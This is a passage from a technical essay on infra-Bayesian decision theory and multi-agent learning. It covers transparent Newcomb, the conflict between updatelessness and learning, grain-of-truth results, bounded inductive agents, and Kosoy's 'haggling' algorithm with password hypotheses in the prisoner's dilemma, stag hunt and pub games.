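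Delay also weakens a finite Nirvana. Suppose Nirvana gives the maximum reward of 1 in every round after the agent reaches it, and Omega lowers the agent's reward by 0.1 a round from now on if it dislikes what it expects the agent to do in round 1,000. If γ is 0.99, the rounds from the thousandth onwards carry only about 0.004% of the total weight, so the prospect of Nirvana makes up for almost none of the roughly 0.1 that an agent loses when Omega misjudges it. If γ is 0.9999, those rounds carry about 90% of the weight, so a fixed delay matters less as γ approaches 1. But Omega could also predict the agent's actions in later and later rounds as γ rises, a case Appel left as an open problem.

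### Two repairs

Appel and Kosoy describe two ways of keeping Nirvana when the predictor is perfect. One puts the noise into the agent instead of Omega. The agent forms an intention, then does the opposite if a coin lands on "explore", which it rarely does. Omega foresees how the coin will land and predicts the agent's intention. The agent goes to Nirvana if its intention on seeing the boxes differs from the one Omega predicted.

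Suppose an agent intends to one-box only if box B is full, but Omega expects it to intend to take both boxes whatever it sees. On an ordinary round, box B is empty and the agent takes both, so nothing reveals Omega's mistake. On an exploring round, Omega expects the agent to do the opposite of the predicted intention and one-box, so it fills box B. The agent sees the full box and intends to one-box. The coin makes it reach for both boxes, but its intention has already contradicted the prediction, so it goes to Nirvana. If each round has a 1% chance of being an exploring round and Omega predicts correctly, this agent earns $99 on average, and one that always intends to take both earns $1.99.

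The other repair needs no exploration. It allows an event to have an infinitesimal probability, greater than zero but smaller than any positive real number. If Omega wrongly expects two-boxing, box B is empty with probability 1, but there is an infinitesimal chance that it is full and that the agent proves Omega wrong. Since Nirvana is infinite, this counts as an infinite expected reward. Without infinitesimals, the mispredicting environment is worth ∞ at every positive error rate ε, but its ordinary limit as ε falls to 0 is worth only $1. The infinitesimal probability removes this sudden drop. Appel and Kosoy prove that one can translate any acausal hypothesis into a set of environments of this kind and back.

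Each repair has a drawback. The exploring agent must sometimes act against its own intentions, and the infinitesimal version works only if the reward in Nirvana is infinite, because an infinitesimal chance of a finite reward has negligible expected value. Kosoy has conceded that variants built specifically to weaken the pseudocausality condition may be contrived.

### Should a learner be able to do this?

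Kosoy leans towards thinking that we should not expect agents to succeed against a perfect predictor here. An agent that believes the rules of transparent Newcomb and is disposed to take both boxes expects never to see a full box B. If it does see one, its hypothesis about the game is false, and a learner has to drop a false hypothesis and act on the others it holds. Under updateless theory, the agent should keep following the policy that was best under the hypothesis it has just refuted, which Kosoy considers "too updateless."

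Experience may not teach an ordinary learner what each action is worth. Suppose the game repeats, and the learner keeps separate averages for what each action earns when box B is full and when it is empty. Omega foresees every choice, including the experiments, so box B is full only in rounds when the learner would one-box. The learner therefore never finds out what taking both boxes would earn when box B is full. If it favours actions that it has not tried, it will always plan to take both boxes the next time box B is full, and so box B will never be full. If it assumes that untried actions are worth nothing, it soon settles on one-boxing and earns $100 a round. The first learner earns $99 a round less than the second because of an assumption that neither can test.

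Making Omega fallible gives this learner the missing data but doesn't help it. Whenever box B is full, the learner earns $101 by taking both boxes and $100 by taking only B, so it learns to take both, which is the same failure as in XOR blackmail. If Omega errs 1% of the time, the learner ends up with about $2 a round.

Some decision problems are unfair tests of an agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed timeless decision theory, a close relative of updateless theory, gave the extreme example of a problem that rewards agents for choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Kosoy proposes that a problem must be pseudocausal to count as fair, because learnability fails without pseudocausality. She accepts that in problems that are not pseudocausal, an agent may fail to act as its earlier self would have wanted. She also allows that a suitable criterion may lie between pseudocausality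 and the weaker one that updateless theory uses.

The critic who called Nirvana a trick was not persuaded, and saw the failure in transparent Newcomb as confirming the earlier objection rather than as an edge case. The critic expected a good learning agent to solve such problems "despite the difficulties". Kosoy replied that there is probably an impossibility theorem, but she has not stated or proved one.

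Such a theorem would need to assume more than a repeated game and a perfect predictor. Trial and error over whole policies works here because the learner commits to a policy before Omega fills the box, though it must still follow that policy after it sees the money. The two policies that one-box on a full box average $100 a round, and the other two average $1 and $0, so the learner finds a good one quickly. Kosoy's argument is more convincing for an agent that reconsiders after every observation, or that has too many policies to try them all. Pseudocausality therefore looks more like a limit on certain kinds of learner than a test of which problems are fair.

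The conflict between learning and updatelessness also arises without a perfect predictor. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* considers a counterfactual mugging in which Omega tosses the coin once but asks for $100 repeatedly. A fully updateless agent pays every time, however long ago it learned that the coin fell tails, because paying was the better policy before the toss. The essay defines a condition called Eventual Learning, under which an agent eventually behaves as if it has updated on any given fact. An agent that meets this condition eventually stops paying. Without claiming that every rational agent must meet the condition, the essay uses it to show that an updateless agent can refuse to learn. The usual claims that updateless theory solves decision problems, however, assume that the agent has learned what problem it faces.

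Kosoy agrees that no agent can both be perfectly updateless and learn, and compares the difficulty to that of traps. An agent that avoids traps has to rely on its prior, so it will never discover some opportunities it was too cautious to try. She prefers a compromise in which the agent is updateless about physical facts but learns about logical ones, such as what a given program outputs.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

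Kosoy later corrected part of her argument. She had said that the theory's counterfactuals counted against success in transparent Newcomb, citing infra-Bayesian physicalism, a later variant of the theory. Her spouse Marcus pointed out that she had mischaracterised that variant. She now says that in a straightforward version of the repeated game, a physicalist agent would one-box on seeing the full box.

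The agents discussed so far describe the world in terms of their own actions and observations. In a later interview on AXRP, Kosoy gave an example of how this can go wrong. If someone throws a towel over an AI's camera, every pixel turns black. The AI then takes seriously the hypothesis that the laws of physics change when all its pixels are black, because that hypothesis is simple from its point of view, though a physicist would find it absurd. A physicalist agent instead has hypotheses about the universe as a whole. It knows its own source code, looks for places where the universe runs that code, and expects to see the inputs that the code receives there. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, defines these hypotheses over both physical states and the results of computations, and gives a mathematical operation, the bridge transform, that determines roughly which computations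 a universe carries out.

Such an agent can treat Omega's simulation as another place where its own code runs, but it still departs from updateless theory in some cases. In one of Kosoy's examples, the agent presses button A or button B and then plays Newcomb's problem with an opaque box. Omega fills the box only if the agent would one-box whichever button it pressed. The agent is not allowed to randomise. With the usual prizes, an updateless agent one-boxes after either button and earns $1 million.

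A physicalist agent that presses A may regard the version of itself that pressed B as "not really me", because its code did not choose B, and so may treat that version's behaviour as unpredictable.

| After pressing A | If it would one-box after B | If it would two-box after B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

An agent that follows the maximin rule takes both boxes and earns $1,000. The updateless agent does better because its policy covers both buttons, including the one it doesn't press.

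In Kosoy's other example, Omega fills the box if the agent would one-box after seeing a green light, but the light is always red. The updateless agent plans to one-box after green, so it can take both boxes after red and still get the money. A physicalist agent might take both boxes after either colour, because if it remembered a green light, it would conclude that its assumptions about the world were wrong.

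None of this yet shows what a physicalist agent would learn. When Kosoy made these claims, she and Appel had not worked out a learning theory for the variant, and the implementation by Aryal and colleagues covers only the original theory. Kosoy has since proposed that a physicalist agent should aim to learn computable mathematics, which it can do with enough computing power if computations have no side effects. She also proposed that it should rely on its prior about the physical universe, where traps make learning impossible in general.

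## Two learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma

Unlike Omega, which follows a fixed rule, a second learner has its own rewards and changes its policy as it learns how the first one behaves. In the simplest test, the same two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma, and each sees the other's move after every round. In the table, the first number in each cell is the first player's payoff.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
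|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First player defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player always earns 1 more in the current round by defecting, but both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Mutual cooperation is also Pareto-efficient, meaning no other outcome gives one player more without giving the other less.

Learners that credit rewards to single actions tend to defect, much as they tended to two-box when the predictor read their probabilities. If the other player cooperates in a fraction q of rounds, independently of the learner's current move, cooperating earns 2q on average and defecting earns 1 + 2q. Defecting looks better at every q, so the players end up with about 1 each per round.

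### Learning to predict the other player

A player that could predict how the other responds to its moves might do better. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players who know the game learn to predict each other if each one's prior gives positive probability to the policy the other follows. Their play then approaches a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither player could earn more by changing its policy alone. A prior that meets this condition is said to contain a "grain of truth", and finding such priors is called the grain-of-truth problem.

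In a small example from *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016), each player considers policies that cooperate until some round t, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The only other policy it considers never defects first. If a patient player is sure that the other will first defect in round 10, its best reply is to defect in round 9, which earns 3 in that round instead of 2. This reply is one of the policies considered, as is the best reply to any other beliefs about those policies. The players therefore reach an equilibrium in which, depending on their priors, they either cooperate forever or both defect from some round onwards.

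The example no longer works if we add tit-for-tat, the policy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. A player that has defected may now benefit from cooperating again, because the other may be playing tit-for-tat and would then resume cooperation. No policy on the list defects first and then returns to cooperation, so the best reply may no longer be on it. Leike and colleagues call this typical of Bayesian agents.

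The economist John Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that the difficulty arises in many games. If players can learn to predict every policy in a reasonably broad set, their best replies usually fall outside that set. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, explains this with two players who earn something only when they choose different sides of a coin. Suppose each believes that the other plays heads with some fixed probability in every round, and can learn any such probability. If both always play heads, each learns this about the other and would do better to switch to tails. So always playing heads is not a best reply to everything a player might learn, and neither is playing heads with any other fixed probability.

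Norman's solution requires players to be able to learn fewer patterns of play. Two players who both want to earn something would not go on playing heads against each other, so neither needs to be able to learn that pattern. Norman proves that play approaches an equilibrium if the players can learn to predict the play that their own near-best replies produce, and that suitable beliefs exist in many coordination games. In one example, each player knows that the other's moves depend on at most a certain number of recent rounds, and starts with a uniform prior over such policies. The difficulty remains in games like matching pennies, where players have to randomise in equilibrium because one wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ.

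Nachbar's theorem does not cover the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is always better within a single round. If each player believes that the other cooperates with some fixed probability, both defect from the start, and "always defect" is one of the policies each thought the other might follow. Their beliefs fit their behaviour and they are in equilibrium, but they earn only 1 each. Bayesian learning may therefore lead to the worst equilibrium even where it works.

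Leike and colleagues solve the grain-of-truth problem for a very large class of policies by giving every player a reflective oracle. This imaginary device answers questions about the probable output of any program, including programs that consult the oracle, and may answer at random where a definite answer would contradict itself. Leike and colleagues prove that players who use Thompson sampling approach an approximate Nash equilibrium, even in a game they do not know at first. In Thompson sampling, a player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and follows the best policy for it for a while. The drawback, as *Infra-Bayesian haggling* points out, is that all the players must use the same self-consistent set of oracle answers (fixed point), and an enormous number of these sets exist.

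*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives a full proof for Kalai and Lehrer's original case of Bayesian players in a known repeated game. The 2016 paper had not proved this case correctly. A computer can approximate these players' policies ever more closely, but it cannot compute how close each approximation is.

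### What each player can secure alone

Infra-Bayesian learners don't need a grain of truth in this sense, because a hypothesis can leave the other player's behaviour unspecified. The least informative hypothesis allows any behaviour by the other player. Under it, a player's worst-case payoff is 0 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so the most it can guarantee, called its maximin payoff, is 1.

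*Infra-Bayesian haggling* proves that if a simple learner has finitely many hypotheses and one of them is true, the learner's payoff comes to equal or exceed what that hypothesis guarantees as γ approaches 1. The proof rules out traps by assuming that the learner can always return to the starting point of each hypothesis. No sequence of moves can refute a hypothesis that allows everything, so the result ensures that each player earns at least about 1 a round in the long run. Each player needs to know only its own payoffs and doesn't have to model the other player.

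In some games, the maximin payoff depends on what the other player can foresee. If a win in matching pennies is worth 1 and a loss 0, a player that tosses its coin is guaranteed an average of one half if the other player can't foresee the tosses, and nothing if it can. In the prisoner's dilemma, the maximin payoff is 1 whether or not the other player can foresee the moves, because randomising doesn't help in either case.

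Both learners earn at least as much as they would in some equilibrium, but this is a weak result because nearly every outcome that both players could accept is an equilibrium outcome. By the folk theorem for repeated games, if a pattern of moves gives each player an average payoff above its maximin payoff, and the players are patient enough, some Nash equilibrium yields those average payoffs. In one such equilibrium, both players follow the pattern, and each defects forever once the other departs from it.

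| Repeating pattern | First player's average | Second player's average | Equilibrium if γ is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both cooperate, then both defect | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.71 |
| Both cooperate twice, then only the second player cooperates | 2.33 | 1.33 | 0.83 |
| Both cooperate | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

In the last row, a player that defects gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in every later round. Discounted to the time of the defection, those losses total γ/(1 − γ), which is at least 1 when γ is at least one half. In the third row, the second player accepts being exploited for a round because refusing would end the cooperation, and it still earns more than 1 on average. Even more unequal patterns are possible, up to an average of almost 2.5 for one player and just over 1 for the other.

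The infra-Bayesian guarantee is consistent with every row of the table, so it does not determine whether two learners will cooperate. It also does not ensure that they are in equilibrium. A player that always defects against tit-for-tat earns about 1 a round, which satisfies the guarantee, but could earn 2 by cooperating.

A stricter definition of equilibrium does not narrow the range much. In *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) require that the same policies remain optimal after every history for all sufficiently high discount factors. They find that a folk theorem still holds, with an adjusted minimum payoff, if the players can see each other's moves. All four patterns in the table meet the stricter definition.

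More specific hypotheses can raise the guarantee. If a learner considers it possible that the other player plays tit-for-tat, and this is true, the learner is guaranteed to eventually earn about 2. But when the other player is also a learner, it probably doesn't follow any of the policies the first learner considers possible. For this case, Kosoy proposes haggling, in which both players start with ambitious hypotheses and drop them as play refutes them.

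### Why tit-for-tat is not enough

Two tit-for-tat players cooperate in every round, and neither can gain by switching to another policy if γ is at least one half. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, and the definition of equilibrium gives no basis for choosing between the two pairs. Repetition alone therefore does not solve the prisoner's dilemma, although people often conclude that it does.

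The cooperative equilibrium also depends on how the players value the future. Suppose the game lasts exactly 100 rounds and all of them count equally. Nobody can punish a defection in round 100, so both players defect there. A defection in round 99 then changes nothing in round 100, so both defect in round 99 as well. The same argument applies to each earlier round, so the only equilibrium outcome is defection throughout. Kosoy points out that two tit-for-tat players are still very nearly in equilibrium when the game is long. The most either can gain by deviating is 1 in total, or 0.01 per round, by defecting only in the last round.

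The larger problem is that somebody designed tit-for-tat for this game, and the question is whether a general learner would arrive at anything like it. Learning to cooperate *with* tit-for-tat is fairly easy. The learner is in much the same position as the agent whose predictor filled box B if the agent had one-boxed in the previous round, and it succeeds if it attributes later rewards to its earlier moves. But when both players are learning, neither faces a fixed rule.

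Learners also have to experiment, which tit-for-tat handles badly. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects once as an experiment, the other copies the defection in the next round, while the first returns to cooperating. They then take turns exploiting each other, averaging 1.5 each per round until another deviation breaks the cycle. Against a player that defects forever after one defection, a learner that tries defecting once can never again earn more than 1 in a round.

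### Bounded inductive agents

Many learning algorithms for games minimise external regret, the measure used for Exp3. A player's external regret is how much more it would have earned by playing its best single action in every round, against the moves the other player actually made. If two players cooperate for 100 rounds, each earns 200 but would have earned 300 by defecting against the same 100 moves, so each has an external regret of 100. Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin (2025) note in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* that mutual defection is the only outcome of this game that leaves neither player with external regret. Two players that both bring this regret to zero therefore end up earning 1 each per round.

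Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) object to this standard in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*. The standard fails in Newcomb-like problems much as it did for Exp3 in counterfactual mugging. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that always one-boxes earns 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, while an agent that always two-boxes earns 0.25 and has no regret.

Their own criterion refers only to rewards that the agent actually receives. In every round, the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward. Each hypothesis likewise recommends an option and promises a reward. A "boundedly rational inductive agent" meets two conditions:

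- In the long run, its estimates do not exceed its rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must test it infinitely often by doing what it recommends. The total by which rewards in those tests fall short of the promises must grow without limit.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much loses its wealth, but it receives a small allowance whose total grows without limit, so it can always bid again later. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests.

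This agent learns to one-box. Suppose Omega always predicts correctly, and one hypothesis recommends taking only box B, with a predicted payoff of $1 million. The hypothesis passes every test, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times. The agent's estimates must therefore rise to $1 million. Since those estimates may not exceed its earnings on average, the agent must earn that much, which it can do only by one-boxing in almost every round.

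Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for two such agents playing each other. In the long run, each agent earns at least its maximin payoff, the most it can guarantee itself without randomising. For any outcome that gives both agents more than this, some pair of agents that meets the criterion plays arbitrarily close to that outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, such a pair can cooperate in nearly every round. These agents consider only the current round's reward, so fear of retaliation does not explain their cooperation, and the theory may also be relevant to copies that meet only once.

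The proof shows how much coordination this takes. Suppose both agents always estimate 1.5 and, in a randomly selected 90% of rounds, both cooperate without testing anything. In each remaining round, one agent tests hypotheses while the other defects. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 3 earns only 1 in every test, so the agent may reject it. A hypothesis that recommends cooperating and promises 2 earns 0 in every test and also fails, even though cooperating earns 2 in the 90% of rounds without tests.

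Both agents meet the criterion, since they earn at least 1.8 on average and every hypothesis that promises more than 1.5 has a bad record. But they must share a source of randomness, and each must punish the other exactly when the other is testing. The theorem shows that agents that are rational in this sense can cooperate, but it gives no reason to expect cooperation between agents that different people built separately. It also allows pairs that earn barely more than 1.

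### Populations with conventions

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues begin with a population whose members already work well together, and ask how an outsider could join in. Their example is a hospital where surgeons who have never met can operate together because they share conventions. They call a population "socially intelligent" if, with high probability, it satisfies two conditions. First, each member's external regret per round stays small against any partner. Second, any two members do about as well as they would in some equilibrium of the single-round game that no other equilibrium improves on for both players.

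In coordination games like the earlier one, where both players earn twice as much by matching on a as by matching on b, the second condition rules out settling on b, which two learners without regret may do. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, the only equilibrium of a single round is mutual defection, so a population that always defects counts as socially intelligent. A population that always cooperates does not, because each member could have earned 1 more per round by defecting against the same moves. The definition therefore requires no more than the maximin payoff in the prisoner's dilemma.

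A population's conventions are hard for an outsider to guess because members may recognise each other by a handshake, a sequence of opening moves that carries information, and treat anyone who gets it wrong as a stranger. If a partner opens with five signals, each chosen from ten, there are 100,000 possible openings, and the outsider may have to guess the right reply to any it has not seen. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues prove that knowing that a population is socially intelligent is not enough to cooperate with it reliably, and that the number of recorded interactions an outsider needs can grow exponentially with the length of the handshake.

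With enough records, the outsider can imitate a member during the opening rounds and learn its partner's preferences. It then commits to a fixed mixture of actions, chosen so that the partner does well by playing its best reply. This works because the partner has low regret against any opponent, so it will learn to reply well. The method needs records of only the opening rounds, and so requires far less data than imitating a member throughout. It assumes that the population already has conventions, and leaves open how learners without conventions would develop them.

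### Players who meet strangers

Kosoy has also proposed replacing the two fixed players with two large populations. In each round, every player plays a randomly drawn member of the other population. Each player then dies with probability 1 − γ, and a newcomer with no memories takes its place. A player knows only the history of its own games. In the long run, the share of players who have played t games is γᵗ(1 − γ), so at γ = 0.99 the average player has played 99 games.

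Whatever policies the players follow, there is at least one fixed point, a mix of histories in each population that stays the same after another round of games, deaths and births. The proof applies Schauder's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that a continuous map from a compact, convex set to itself leaves at least one point unmoved. At a fixed point, the opponents' moves look like independent draws from an unchanging distribution, so a player can learn its best reply by counting past moves. As γ approaches 1, players live longer and nearly all have had time to learn, so the average behaviour in each population approaches a Nash equilibrium of the single-round game.

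This avoids the grain-of-truth problem, because no player needs to model another learner's reasoning. It also removes the reason to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Each round pairs a player with a stranger who knows nothing about its past moves, so nobody can punish it for defecting or reward it for cooperating. The only equilibrium of a single round is mutual defection, and everyone earns about 1. The argument covers only populations that are already at a fixed point. The distribution of ages provably converges from any initial distribution, but whether the players' behaviour also converges is an open question.

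## Two learners that lower their demands until they agree

*Infra-Bayesian haggling*, which expands a draft by Kosoy, proposes an algorithm that might earn two learners more than their maximin payoffs. Each learner starts by acting as if the other will concede a lot. When the other's moves contradict this hypothesis, the learner tries one in which the other concedes less. The two keep lowering their demands until their hypotheses can both be true.

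Each learner has a finite set of hypotheses about the other's behaviour and assigns each hypothesis a prior weight. The value of a hypothesis is the highest payoff the learner can guarantee itself if the hypothesis is true. The learner then follows five steps.

1. List the hypotheses that fit everything that has happened so far.
2. Keep only those with the highest value.
3. Draw one of these at random, in proportion to their prior weights.
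4. Work out the policy that is best if that hypothesis is true.
5. Follow this policy until the other player's moves refute the hypothesis, then go back to step 1.

This is the same optimism used in UCB, which chooses options that could still turn out well. The two learners can have different priors and different sets of hypotheses, and neither needs to know the other's preferences.

### Hypotheses as small machines

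Each hypothesis is a finite-state machine. For every state and every move by the learner, it specifies which moves the other player might make. The next state depends on both players' moves. The hypotheses contain no probabilities, so a single excluded move refutes a hypothesis permanently.

Tit-for-tat needs two states. The table also shows a looser hypothesis, which leaves open how the other player responds to a defection.

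| State | Other's move (tit-for-tat) | Other's move (looser hypothesis) | Next state if the learner cooperates | Next state if the learner defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly (start) | Cooperate | Cooperate | Friendly | Unfriendly |
| Unfriendly | Defect | Either | Friendly | Unfriendly |

Both hypotheses have a value of 2, because the learner can earn 2 a round under either one by always cooperating. The looser one is true of more opponents, including some who overlook an occasional defection. The hypothesis that allows any behaviour needs only one state. Every learner's set includes it, so at least one hypothesis always remains.

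The hypotheses must also be resettable, meaning the learner can get back to the start from any state. Under tit-for-tat, it only has to cooperate once. Grim, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever, is not resettable. A learner that meets Grim will probably first test the hypothesis that its opponent always cooperates, so it will defect and permanently lose Grim's cooperation. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* mentions that weaker conditions than resettability would also be enough.

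### What one learner can count on

The guarantee for a single learner with a true hypothesis is the proposal's Proposition 1, and its proof also bounds the error. If the true hypothesis is h, the learner's total discounted payoff u satisfies

u ≥ V(h, γ) − (1 − γ) × 3 × |H| × N² × R.

V(h, γ) is the value of h at discount factor γ, |H| is the number of hypotheses, N is the largest number of states in any of them, and R is the difference between the highest and lowest reward in a round. The last term vanishes as γ approaches 1.

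Convergence can be slow. With 100 hypotheses of up to 5 states each and rewards from 0 to 3, the product 3 × |H| × N² × R is 3 × 100 × 25 × 3 = 22,500. At γ = 0.999999, when the learner looks about a million rounds ahead, it loses at most about 0.02 a round. At γ = 0.999 the bound is 22.5 a round, which is uninformative because no learner can lose more than 3.

The proof depends on the learner's optimism. Nothing can refute h, so h is always available in step 2, and any false hypothesis the learner prefers must have at least as high a value. Until the other player refutes that false hypothesis, the hypothesis's machine describes play correctly. If the machine returns to an earlier state, the other player could repeat the moves in between forever without contradicting the hypothesis. If the learner's average payoff over such a loop were much below the hypothesis's value, the hypothesis would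 not have had that value. Serious losses can therefore occur only in rounds outside these loops, and each hypothesis has at most about N of those. The second factor of N arises because a loop may begin in a state from which the learner needs up to N rounds to get back to the start.

A second proposition extends the result to the infinite list of all such machines. The learner uses only the first few when γ is low and adds more as γ rises, slowly enough that the error keeps shrinking.

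Against another learner, this may still guarantee only the maximin payoff. Any higher payoff has to come from how the two learners interact, and that part of the proposal is conjecture.

### Passwords

Because a learner does not know what would get the other player to cooperate, the proposal gives it many hypotheses of the form "if I first play this sequence of moves, the other will do its part from then on, as long as I do mine". The sequence is called a password. The other player may do anything while the learner is entering it. If the learner makes a wrong move, it must enter the password again from the start.

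Passwords only make each player try to cooperate at irregular times, so that eventually both try at once. Neither player reacts to the other's passwords, which carry no information, unlike the handshakes in a population with conventions.

The stag hunt is the simplest illustration. Two hunters each choose between stag and rabbit. A hunter who chooses rabbit gets 1 whatever the other does. A hunter who chooses stag gets 3 if the other does too, and nothing otherwise. Both hunting stag is the only Pareto-efficient outcome. Two learners that both began with the hypothesis "the other always hunts stag" would succeed in the first round. Suppose instead that player 1 begins with the password (rabbit, rabbit) and player 2 with (rabbit, stag, rabbit).

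| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rabbit | Rabbit | |
| 2 | Rabbit | Stag | Player 1 completes its password |
| 3 | Stag | Rabbit | Player 1 expected stag and drops its hypothesis; player 2 completes its password |
| 4 | Rabbit | Stag | Player 2 expected stag and drops its hypothesis |
| 5 | Stag | Rabbit | |
| 6 | Rabbit | Rabbit | Both complete their second passwords |
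| 7 onwards | Stag | Stag | Both hypotheses hold |

From round 7 each player sees exactly what its hypothesis led it to expect, so neither ever changes its policy again.

*Infra-Bayesian haggling* conjectures that in any game with a single Pareto-efficient outcome, learners of this kind find that outcome with a probability that tends to 1 as they consider larger machines. The conjecture requires password hypotheses to keep at least a fixed share of the prior weight and to vary enough in length. The supporting argument is that the learners have many chances to finish passwords at the same time. If machines have up to 20 states and passwords hold half the prior weight, each learner completes a new password about every 40 rounds. Within 40 rounds, two learners' finishing times can combine in 40 × 40 = 1,600 ways. Each learner has about 2²⁰ (a million) passwords to try, so they should finish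 together long before they run out.

This is a plausible estimate, but nobody has specified how much variation in length is enough. The argument also assumes that passwords of all lengths are equally attractive. But a shorter password has a slightly higher value at any γ below 1, because the learner wastes fewer rounds on it, so step 2 would always pick the shortest. The argument seems to work only if step 2 ignores such small differences.

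### Coming down from 3

The prisoner's dilemma has many Pareto-efficient outcomes, so the players also have to agree on which one to play. Passwords now lead into a repeating cycle of moves, such as three rounds in which both players cooperate and then one in which only the other player cooperates.

A learner's demand is the value of its current hypothesis. Both players start by demanding 3, the value of the simple hypothesis "the other always cooperates". Defecting is the best policy under that hypothesis, so both defect in round 1 and both hypotheses fail. Each player then tries hypotheses with slightly lower values, for example that the other will cooperate in nine rounds out of ten despite being defected against, which would be worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. These fail too, because two players cannot both exploit each other most of the time.

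The payoffs of the game determine which demands are compatible. If player 1 averages x, the most that player 2 can average is 3 − x/2 when x is at most 2, and 6 − 2x when x is higher. Demands of 2.5 each are still too high, but demands of 2 each are just compatible. Where the players end up depends on how quickly each runs through its ambitious hypotheses.

| Player 1's prior, compared with player 2's | Player 1 earns | Player 2 earns | Repeating pattern |
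|---|---|---|---|
| Equally ambitious | 2 | 2 | Both cooperate |
| Slightly less ambitious | 1.5 | 2.25 | Both cooperate three times, then only player 1 cooperates |
| Much less ambitious | 1 | 2.5 | Both cooperate, then only player 1 cooperates |
| Much less ambitious (more likely result) | 1 | 1 | Both defect |

When player 1 is much less ambitious, its demand falls to 1 while player 2 still demands nearly 3. Player 1 may then try a password hypothesis in which the other player exploits it every second round, and this can succeed once player 2's demand has fallen to 2.5. But the hypothesis that allows anything is also worth 1, has a large prior weight because it is simple, and cannot be refuted by any move. After drawing that hypothesis, player 1 defects forever. Player 2's remaining hypotheses then fail one after another until player 2 also demands only 1.

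A stubborn learner thus does better than a modest one only while the difference between them is small. A designer who knew the other learner's prior would want to build a slightly more ambitious one, but could end up with 1 instead of 2 if they made it too ambitious.

Cooperation lasts once the players reach it, even though either could earn 3 in the next round by defecting. Under a player's current hypothesis, a wrong move sends it back to the start, where the other player may do anything and it has to enter the password again. The player has also dropped every hypothesis that would have justified a higher demand. An ordinary learner that averages the payoffs of single moves has no record of failed demands, and it gradually moves towards defection.

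### Two pubs

Battle of the sexes, which *Infra-Bayesian haggling* calls the Schelling Pub game, is an easier problem. Two friends prefer different pubs, but each cares more about being together than about which pub they go to. Suppose each friend gets 3 from an evening together in their favourite pub, 2 from an evening together in the other, 1 from an evening alone in their favourite, and 0 from an evening alone in the other. Each begins by demanding 3. As they lower their demands, they should settle on going together to one pub on some evenings and the other on the rest. If they split the evenings equally, each gets an average of 2.5.

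Stubbornness does less damage in this game than in the prisoner's dilemma, where the best reply to a player that always defects is to defect. Here, a friend who always goes to their favourite pub gets at least 1 whatever the other does. The other's best reply is to come along, which gives the stubborn friend 3 and the other 2.

Many divisions of the evenings are efficient, but a simplicity prior, which gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions, makes some more likely than others. Taking turns is easier to describe than going to the first pub on 37 evenings out of 100, so both friends are likely to try it sooner. People similarly coordinate on Schelling points, which are outcomes that stand out as natural choices. If three people can win a prize by all putting the letters A, B and C in the same order without consulting one another, most choose ABC. Haggling could explain how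 learners with no shared culture come to favour the same outcome, as long as their ideas of simplicity are similar enough.

### How far this is from a theorem

With finitely many hypotheses, each player eventually stops switching. Both then follow fixed machines, and their play repeats in a cycle. The proposal's conjecture is that in a two-player game, either the payoffs from this cycle are close to Pareto-efficient, or one player gets only its maximin payoff while the other plays a best reply, as in mutual defection. Kosoy calls the outcomes haggling equilibria and says that the typical one in a two-player game is efficient, whereas the folk theorem allows Nash equilibria almost anywhere above the maximin payoffs.

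Random behaviour is one obstacle to a proof. A player that defects at random in 1% of rounds fits no hypothesis in the set except the one that allows any behaviour. The closest other hypothesis is a machine that cooperates 99 times and then defects once, and the first defection at any other time refutes it. If hypotheses included probabilities, the learner would need a statistical test instead of outright refutation, and it would sometimes drop a true hypothesis or keep a false one. Kosoy expects the deterministic case to be fairly straightforward and the general one to be much messier.

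Passwords can also fail by accident. Step 1 checks every hypothesis against the whole history, even hypotheses that the learner has not yet acted on. While a player is still demanding 2.8, it may happen to enter a password that belongs to a hypothesis worth 2, cooperate, and see the other defect. This rules out the hypothesis before the player needs it. By the time the two demands are compatible, too few suitable passwords may be left. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* suggests looser password hypotheses that tolerate small deviations in the final cycle if these do not change its value, so that enough of them might survive.

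In the stag hunt, it is enough for the players to complete their passwords at the same moment, but in the prisoner's dilemma they must also be at the same point in their cycles. Suppose both expect a cycle with three rounds of mutual cooperation and one round in which only player 2 defects. If player 2 defects in the first round but player 1 expects the defection in the last, player 1's hypothesis fails immediately.

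The argument also covers only learners that always act on the most optimistic surviving hypothesis. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* describes this as the biggest obstacle to calling the result natural, since ideally one would show that any learner with good guarantees behaves this way. Each learner also has a fixed γ and a fixed set of hypotheses. A learner that kept adding hypotheses would occasionally leave a good cycle to try for more, which could also refute the other player's hypothesis. The two would then have to coordinate again using new, longer passwords.

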